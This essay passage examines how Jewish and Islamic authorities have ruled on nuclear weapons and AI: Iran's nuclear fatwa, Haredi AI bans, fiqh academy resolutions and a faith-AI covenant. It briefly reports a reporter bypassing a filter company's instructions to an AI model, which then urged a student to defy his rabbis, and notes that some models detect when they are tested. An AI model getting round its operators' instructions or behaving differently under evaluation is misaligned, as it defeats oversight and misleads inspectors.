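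David Novak's essay approaches nuclear war through the ban on wanton destruction. The ban fits nuclear war better than it fits AI, because its source, Deuteronomy 20:19, is a law of war. An army that may not cut down fruit trees during a siege can hardly be allowed to poison the land they grow in. Maimonides also requires a besieging army to leave one side of a city open so that people can escape, which would be impossible in a nuclear war.

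The Talmud also contains a numerical limit. Samuel says that a king is not punished for killing one-sixth of the world (Shevuot 35b), and Tosafot explain that he means a war the king chooses to fight. A large nuclear exchange could easily kill more than that. But the limit does not apply to defensive war, which is obligatory and is the most important case.

Immanuel Jakobovits, who wrote the volume's title essay, had dealt with the defensive case in 1962, before he became Britain's chief rabbi. Jewish law allows people to kill an attacker to survive, but in his view this permission lapses when the defence would destroy the defender as well, because it would save nobody. He concluded that a war likely to destroy both nations, and perhaps the whole human race, can never be justified, and that surrender is the only moral choice if the alternative is mutual destruction. His argument requires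 no estimate of how many people would die. It forbids fighting such a war but does not by itself forbid a state from keeping the weapons without firing them. A halakhist could even allow the state to threaten to use them, as a bluff that saves lives.

A columnist in Jewish Journal goes further and wants to rid the world of weapons of mass destruction. The columnist recalls that religious and secular groups lobbied successfully in 2005 against American funding for a new nuclear "bunker buster". Landes, writing on nuclear power in *Judaism's Lessons for a Nuclear Age*, asks for thorough and independent international monitoring of nuclear plants. He compares this monitoring to keeping kosher, which requires obsessiveness, suspicion and a degree of paranoia.

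### Iran's fatwa

The best-known Islamic ruling against nuclear weapons came from Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader of Iran. Shapoo (2026) reports in *With Ali Khamenei gone, who will restrain Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons?* that he gave the fatwa orally in October 2003 and that Iran cited it at the International Atomic Energy Agency in August 2005. Shapoo connects it with the duty to spare non-combatants and with Qur'an 2:190, which allows Muslims to fight those who fight them but forbids them to transgress. On this reasoning, dropping a nuclear bomb on a single city would be as unlawful as a war that ended the world.

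Critics doubt that Khamenei ever issued a proper ruling against nuclear weapons. They say what Iran presented as a fatwa was only the last paragraph of a message to a disarmament conference in 2010. Khamenei sometimes forbade making, storing and using the weapons, and at other times seemed to forbid only their use. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's 'nuclear fatwa' die with him?* (2026) notes that no clear text was ever public, though his website called building and using them a sin. In 2021 he said that Iran could build a bomb if it wanted to but had decided not to because of its "Islamic thinking".

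On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. Naqvi's *The atomic fatwa* explains that Iran had presented his ban on nuclear weapons to other countries as a fatwa, one jurist's opinion, and not as a government decree, which would have stayed in force until a successor repealed it. People who already followed a jurist may keep to his rulings after he dies, but new followers cannot adopt them. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, similarly said in March that fatwas depend on the jurist who issues them, according to NDTV's *Iran's Stance On Nuclear Weapon Development Is Unchanged Says Foreign Minister*. By mid-November, Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, had still not publicly confirmed or withdrawn the ban, according to Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*.

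Pressure to drop the ruling against nuclear weapons has grown. In July, Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026) still praised it as proof that religious reasoning can guide nations toward peace. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of Iran's defence doctrine and of its membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unavoidable, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. Ten days later a general said that rulings on making nuclear bombs may change with circumstances, though he disclaimed any authority to issue one, according to Goldberg's *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (2026). Araghchi said that "for now, our doctrine has not changed", according to Shafaq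 News' *Iranian general*.

The most careful request for a change is a letter to Mojtaba Khamenei from Abdullah al-Daqqaq, who heads a Bahraini seminary in Qom. ABNA's *Sheikh Abdullah al-Daqqaq's Request to the Supreme Leader for a Review* prints it in full. Al-Daqqaq praises the fatwa's religious foundations, then cites the permission to answer an attack in kind (2:194) and the command to prepare force (8:60), on which Rashid Rida based a duty to build modern weapons. He admits that the law also requires Muslims to protect the innocent, and he leaves it to the supreme leader to reconcile these duties. He does not argue that using the bomb would be lawful.

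### Muslim arguments for deterrence

Khamenei's ban never reflected the common Muslim view. Hashmi's survey in *Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), which he edited with Lee, divides Muslim opinion into three positions. Most writers allow Muslim states to acquire weapons of mass destruction to deter attack, a small militant group allows almost any use of them, and another minority rejects them entirely. Hashmi himself argues for nonproliferation. In their *Introduction*, he and Lee observe that these weapons have received very little ethical attention as a class, so the majority he describes comes from a rather small group of writers.

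Faiqa Mahmood, in Arms Control Wonk (2015), gives the argument for deterrence. The Qur'an allows a proportionate response to attack and recommends patience (16:126). Jurists generally forbade weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but many allowed them if the enemy used them first. Al-Ghazali would set the rule aside only to save the whole community. Mahmood concludes that Muslim states may perhaps own nuclear weapons to deter attack but may never use them first. She cannot see how even retaliation could justify the damage.

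Muslim jurists had faced a smaller version of the problem with siege engines. Muhammad is said to have used a mangonel, a stone-throwing machine, against the town of Ta'if, and jurists relied on that report to permit weapons that might hit women and children behind the walls. Theos' *From the Mangonel to Mustard Gas* (2018) argues that this longer history tells more about Muslim thinking than the Iranian case alone. The analogy is weak on the question of humanity's destruction, because a mangonel could destroy a wall or a house but never the besiegers' own country.

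Muzammil Siddiqi, an American Muslim scholar, accepts that Islamic law lets states deter their enemies, but he says that developing or deploying nuclear weapons is forbidden, partly because an accident, earthquake or tsunami could set off a disaster. He also rejects any rule that lets only some states keep the weapons, since the others will always want them.

### From the bomb to AI

The nuclear precedent supports a duty to prevent the destruction of humanity. Writers who want to abolish the bomb and those who want to keep it for deterrence both start from that duty, and none of those discussed here argues that God's promises make it unnecessary. But they disagree about whether possession should be banned. Jakobovits condemns a war of mutual destruction without condemning the arsenal, and most of the Muslims in Hashmi's survey would allow possession.

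Like Rida's duty to arm, their case for deterrence does not carry over easily to AI that its owners may be unable to control. A bomb deters because its owner controls when it is fired. Mahmood's condition that a state must never strike first likewise depends on the state deciding when the weapon is used. If an AI system might act against its owner's wishes, the owner cannot promise this, so a jurist who accepts the bomb on Mahmood's terms has grounds to forbid building the system. Siddiqi's argument from accidents applies even more directly, because in the catastrophic-risk argument the disaster happens without anyone ordering it.

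A government can reply that it intends to build only AI it can control, and that it needs such systems because its rivals will have them. The disagreement is then about whether its engineers can keep control, and under the precedent, inspectors like those Landes wants in nuclear plants would decide that. Unlike the bomb, AI has many peaceful uses, so a ban would give up more benefits, and nobody has yet seen it cause destruction like that at Hiroshima.

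The Iranian case also counts against asking one country to stop alone. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons* quotes the Iran analyst Sina Toossi, who says that advocates of restraint now struggle to explain what Iran gained from staying below the nuclear threshold. Siddiqi's demand for a universal ban at least avoids that difficulty, since it would leave no rival with the weapon.

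## Who can forbid a technology, and whom the ruling binds

Iran's ban on nuclear weapons fell into doubt when Ali Khamenei died, and a religious ban on AI could be just as fragile. Neither Jews nor Muslims have a single authority that all of them must obey, so a ruling binds only those who accept the authority of whoever issued it. Since 2023 several Hasidic groups have banned or restricted AI for their followers, and in 2026 the head of al-Azhar in Cairo warned that it could threaten all of humanity. Almost none of these authorities was thinking of machines that escape human control.

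### How rabbis bind a community

A rabbi's answer binds the person who asked for it. According to the Talmud, someone refused permission by one sage should not ask another for it (Avodah Zarah 7a). To bind people who never asked, rabbis need a decree. Medieval communities enforced decrees with a *herem*, a ban that shut offenders out of prayer, business and marriage. The best-known *herem*, named after Gershom of Mainz (d. 1028), forbids a man to take a second wife. Ashkenazi communities accepted it and most Sephardi communities did not, so polygamy remained lawful for Jews in Cairo for centuries after the ban in Mainz.

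The Talmud also bars rabbis from imposing a decree on the public unless most of the public can abide by it (Avodah Zarah 36a). The discussion concerns olive oil made by non-Jews, which earlier authorities had forbidden and the third-century patriarch Judah Nesi'ah permitted. A court ordinarily cannot cancel another court's decree unless it surpasses that court in wisdom and number, but Judah's court could cancel this one because the ban on oil had never spread among most Jews. Maimonides made this a general rule that a decree has no force if most people never take it up.

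Rabbi Joshua used the same principle after the Romans destroyed the Temple, when some Jews gave up meat and wine in mourning (Bava Batra 60b). He pointed out that by their reasoning they should also give up bread, fruit and water, since people had brought all of these to the Temple. He told them to mourn in ways that most people could manage, such as leaving a patch of wall unplastered.

A ban on using AI is hard to bear for people who earn their living at a computer. A ban on training the most capable systems would be much easier to bear, because very few people train them and everyone else would only have to do without products that don't exist yet. The principle is therefore a serious objection to the Haredi bans but a weak one to a ban that the catastrophic-risk argument might support.

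Conservative rabbis decide questions of law by vote, in a committee with twenty-five voting members. A responsum needs only six votes to become a recognised position, which each congregation's rabbi may then follow or not. In December 2006 the committee approved two opposing responsa on gay and lesbian Jews, with thirteen votes each. One, by Dorff, Nevins and Avram Reisner, opened the way to ordaining gay and lesbian rabbis, and the other upheld the traditional prohibition. The committee approved no opposing responsum to Nevins's on AI, but his too guides the movement's rabbis without binding them.

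### What the Haredi bans are for

On 27 April 2023 the rabbinical court of Skver, a Hasidic group based in New Square, New York, forbade its followers to use AI in any form. Cooper (2025) explains in *Hasidic approaches to AI* that the seventeen signatories treated ChatGPT as a kind of unfiltered internet, which leading rabbis had already prohibited. The court could therefore say it was applying an existing ban. But this reasoning depends on AI being nothing new, so it gives no reason to fear the features that distinguish AI from a website.

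The heads of the Bobov Hasidim and of both branches of Satmar soon joined in that spring, warning their followers against AI (Rockland Daily, *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*). In June twenty-five prominent Haredi rabbis banned chatbots as rife with heresy (Sapir 2023). They forbade chatbots even for business and added that there was "no way of making this permissible" (Israel365 News, *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI*).

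Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that early in 2026 the rabbis of Gur, a large Hasidic group in Israel, called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and forbade any dialogue with it, even for work or with an automated customer service line. They still allow supervised use of tools that only produce an output, such as an image. They object to people becoming addicted to conversation with something that isn't alive. This objection is more precise than Skver's because it identifies the danger as conversation, which a chatbot offers and a website cannot.

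The rabbis met in Lakewood on 4 January 2026 because people could now call or text a chatbot from a phone with no internet connection, bypassing the limits of the "kosher" phones that many Haredim carry. In Israel a rabbinic committee can block such numbers, but according to Israel National News, the United States has no equivalent. According to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*, the rabbis agreed on a day of fasting and prayer, with a half-day fast for people who could not manage a full one alongside their daily duties. They also told schools to promote phone lines that block AI.

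That report uses "existential" to describe a spiritual danger to a way of life. In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene reports that one rabbi feared that people who get used to a chatbot's flattery will not be able to handle friction at home. A Haredi leader told Keene that two Jews who study together connect the divine spark in each of them, and that study becomes sterile when a machine replaces one of them. At a second gathering that week, Malkiel Kotler, one of the heads of Lakewood's main yeshiva, said that a person should not recite the blessing for Torah study over Torah learned through AI, according to The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*. Neither report gives a date for the fast.

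Aaron Teitelbaum leads one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group (Tikvah, 2026). In May 2026 he gave an emergency address to all its institutions, saying that young people were "descending directly into hell" because any phone could reach AI. Earlier technologies could be kept out of the house, but he saw no such remedy for AI. According to Israel National News, he also obliged anyone who knows of a person with a connection to AI to report that person to the school or yeshiva. Reporting to schools is one of the strongest means of enforcement a modern community has, because schools can threaten to turn a family away.

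### Dissent and disobedience

The Nation reports that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood rabbis and argued that AI has kosher uses. Within days of the Skver ban, a follower of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach, had built a filtered chatbot called Kosher.Chat. It claimed not to give authoritative answers on Jewish law, but it answered questions about Jewish law when people asked. Another chatbot, Rav Dicta, draws on rabbinic literature and grew out of a proposal that Chabad representatives made to the computer scientist Moshe Koppel in 2025. Koppel says it is for learning and should not replace a living rabbi.

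Cooper suggests a Hasidic argument for tolerating AI. In kabbalah, *kelipot* are husks of impurity that hide the divine presence. The Satmar leader called AI a *kelipah*, according to the Hebrew edition of Israel National News. But one husk, *kelipat nogah*, is neutral, and like food or speech it becomes holy or unholy depending on how people use it. Cooper thinks language models belong in this category. His suggestion, like Dorff's view that technology is neutral, is limited because it leaves the outcome entirely up to the user.

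The bans have not stopped people from using AI. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site, reported on an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University in which 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week and two thirds asked it questions about Jewish law. An informal survey may well have attracted the people most at ease with technology, so the true share could be much lower. Still, if most of a community ignores a decree, Maimonides' rule raises doubt about whether it ever took effect. Keene told The Nation that a rabbi's strictness doesn't matter if nobody observes his rules.

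Haredi leaders have retreated from seeking a ban on a technology before. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies these communities, told Keene that leaders originally wanted a total ban but settled for filters when they saw that a ban was impossible.

Filters work less well on AI. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, describes how a reporter for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim tested a filtered computer in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The filtering company inserts its instructions into the AI model itself, but the reporter got round them within minutes. The model then encouraged a supposed yeshiva student to enlist in the army against his rabbis' orders. The company could not make the model follow the added instructions reliably, which is a small piece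 of evidence for the second step of the catastrophic-risk argument. But the reporter was trying to get past the filter, so the test doesn't show that the model had aims of its own.

The loss of control that these rabbis fear is the loss of their own authority over what their followers read and whom they consult. Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardic Haredi rabbi, told Spiriton that a chatbot lays out every opinion and lets users choose the easiest, whereas he would never tell a questioner about the opposing views. He said that even a chatbot that never made a mistake would be a rabbi who permits everything.

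In one apparent exception, a Haredi man in Spiriton's article recalled a rabbi saying at a meeting that AI "will destroy the world". The report is second-hand and gives no reasons, so the rabbi may have meant only the world of Torah. The man added that everyone uses AI.

### Muftis and academies

A fatwa is not binding, and a mufti's opinions do not always become law even when the state gives him an official position. An Egyptian court must ask the grand mufti's opinion before it sentences anyone to death, but may disregard his answer. A ruler, however, can choose one of the jurists' competing views and enforce it. Under Article 1801 of the Majalla, if the sultan ordered judges to follow a particular jurist on some question, a judgment based on a contrary opinion had no effect. A fatwa against a technology therefore becomes a general prohibition only when a government adopts it.

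Academies try to give rulings more weight through collective ijtihad. Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's effort to derive a ruling from the sources, and in its collective form many jurists work together, usually with scientific advisers. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy used this method at Doha in 2025, when it adopted Resolution 258, which permits AI by default. Its members had 33 research papers on AI to draw on.

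The scholars could have postponed their ruling on AI. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025) reports that they dealt with twelve topics in five days and postponed some of them. They put off a ruling on eating insects because the issue was complex, and one on stunning birds before slaughter until they had done more research. In favour of ruling on AI without delay, people were already using it widely and would otherwise have been left without guidance.

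Resolution 257, from the same session, is more demanding. It deals with *istishab*, the presumption that an existing ruling continues until there is evidence against it. Before relying on this presumption, a jurist must search fully for such evidence and be reasonably certain that there is none. The default permission for AI is a similar presumption. If the Academy held it to that standard, scholars would have to keep examining the evidence that AI systems escape their makers' control, and the permission would weaken as that evidence grew.

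In Resolution 262, on Islamic banks, the Academy calls its resolutions a "supreme" reference for the member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and for Muslims everywhere. It tells the banks' sharia boards to avoid financial products it has prohibited. This claim has no effect until states and banks accept it, but Islamic finance depends on customers who care about religious approval, so a prohibition from the Academy could influence where they put their money.

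### The warning from al-Azhar

Ahmed al-Tayeb is the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, the mosque and university in Cairo that has taught Sunni scholars for more than a thousand years. His office gives him prestige across the Sunni world but no power to bind Muslims outside Egypt. On 28 June 2026 he received Amina Mohammed, the UN deputy secretary-general, who had come to al-Azhar to launch a UN initiative on AI. According to Elkabany (2026), he said he feared that the rapid spread of AI without ethical controls would stop minds from thinking and creating, and that this threatened the future of all humanity. He also asked what would become of humanity if a few people held the technology and controlled the fate of nations.

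Al-Tayeb describes a universal harm, as the fourth step of the catastrophic-risk argument does, but in his account it happens because people weaken themselves by relying on AI, while a few powerful owners profit. If people lose the habit of thinking, they will also be less able to notice and correct a machine's mistakes, so his fear supports the passive version of the third step. But the owners can rule through AI only if it obeys them, which is the reverse of a runaway machine. When he says that AI should serve people and not control them, he could mean control by the machine or by its owners, though the only controllers he names are human.

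He also chairs the Muslim Council of Elders, a body of scholars based in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 the Council took part in a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva, where its general adviser, Mohamed Abdelsalam, called for a global framework based on justice, responsibility, transparency and human dignity. Gulf News' *Council urges global AI ethics framework to safeguard human dignity and peace* reports that the Council is developing a Global Charter for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence with al-Azhar and other partners. The announcement describes AI as a tool that should promote peace and does not mention a system that its makers cannot stop, though the Council could still add that danger to the charter.

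### The Faith-AI Covenant

In April 2026 representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i and Christian leaders in New York at the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that had previously worked on issues such as extremism and human trafficking, organised the meeting. According to *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press report carried by The Indian Express, the aim is a set of norms that companies will abide by. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a partner in the project, argued that "regulation can't keep up with this" and that religious leaders have experience in guiding people morally.

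Joseph Potasnik, an Orthodox rabbi from Brooklyn, told the meeting that the tree in the Garden of Eden shows how dangerous knowledge without guardrails can be. Diana Gerson, his colleague at the New York Board of Rabbis, cautioned that religious communities have different priorities. That spring Anthropic also held its own two-day events, one for Christians and one for guests from other religions, including Jews and Muslims. DZ Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology at the Shalom Hartman Institute, arrived at the second event quite sceptical and left hopeful, according to Jewish Insider.

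Sceptics doubt that a company can get what it wants from religion. Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports University of Michigan anthropologist Webb Keane's objection that treating religion as a set of separable principles favours some traditions and distorts others. Jewish and Islamic law support his objection. For example, neither side would accept an average of the Sunni ban on donor sperm and Khamenei's permission for it.

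These meetings also concern only part of the second step. Religious leaders can help a company decide which values a model ought to have, but whether training gives the model those values is a technical problem. A company could adopt an excellent moral code and still produce a system that does not follow it.

The Talmud discusses some butchers who agreed that if one of them slaughtered on another's day, the rest would tear up the animal's hide (Bava Batra 9a). One did, the others tore up the hide, and Rava made them pay for it. Rav Papa explained that such an agreement needs the approval of the town's eminent person, if there is one. By analogy, AI companies could bind one another to a safety rule, and faith leaders could be the outsiders who approve it. The butchers' agreement also included a penalty. As Jewish Insider notes, AI companies alone decide what guardrails their products have,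 so they could ignore a covenant that had no penalty.

### From believers to developers

A rabbinic decree does not bind non-Jews, and most developers would not consider themselves bound by a fatwa. But both traditions hold that some obligations apply to everyone. The Noahide laws forbid murder and require societies to set up courts, so a rabbi could argue that every government has a duty to restrain a company that recklessly endangers life. Muslim jurists disagreed over whether God holds non-Muslims to the detailed rules of the law, but all agreed that he calls them to faith. In practice, these obligations constrain a developer only if he accepts them or a government enforces them.

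Believers can also put pressure on companies as customers. In 1890 the shah of Iran granted a British investor a monopoly over the country's tobacco. In December 1891 a fatwa in the name of Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the leading Shi'i jurist of the time, declared that using tobacco amounted to war against the Hidden Imam, the last of the Twelver imams. The fatwa had no authority over the British company that held the monopoly, but so many Iranians stopped smoking that the shah cancelled the concession within weeks.

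A similar boycott of AI would be harder to organise. Iranians had one target and one leading jurist, whereas many companies sell AI and no jurist today speaks for most Muslims. The Lakewood rabbis cannot rely even on their own supporters, since Haredi businesses use AI too. One reader of The Yeshiva World challenged them to prove they were serious by refusing donations from those businesses. The Academy could try to use its influence on Islamic banks, but the largest American AI companies raise most of their money elsewhere.

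Kosher supervision is a more promising model, which Kalman (2026) discusses on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast. Food companies whose owners are not Jewish pay rabbinic agencies to inspect their factories because enough customers look for the label. The agency gets access to the factory and can withdraw its approval. The idea goes back to the Mishnah, which says that a guard over wine in a non-Jew's keeping need not watch it all the time, as long as he comes and goes (Avodah Zarah 4:11), because a keeper who knows the guard may return at any moment is afraid to tamper with it. Inspectors could visit an AI company unannounced in the same way, and its owners would not have to share the inspectors' faith.

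The method works less well on the AI model itself, because some models can detect when they are being tested. A label also covers only what a company sells, so a certificate for OpenAI's public products would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Inspectors would need access to what a company trains and tests before release, but a company with nothing to sell yet would lose no customers by refusing.
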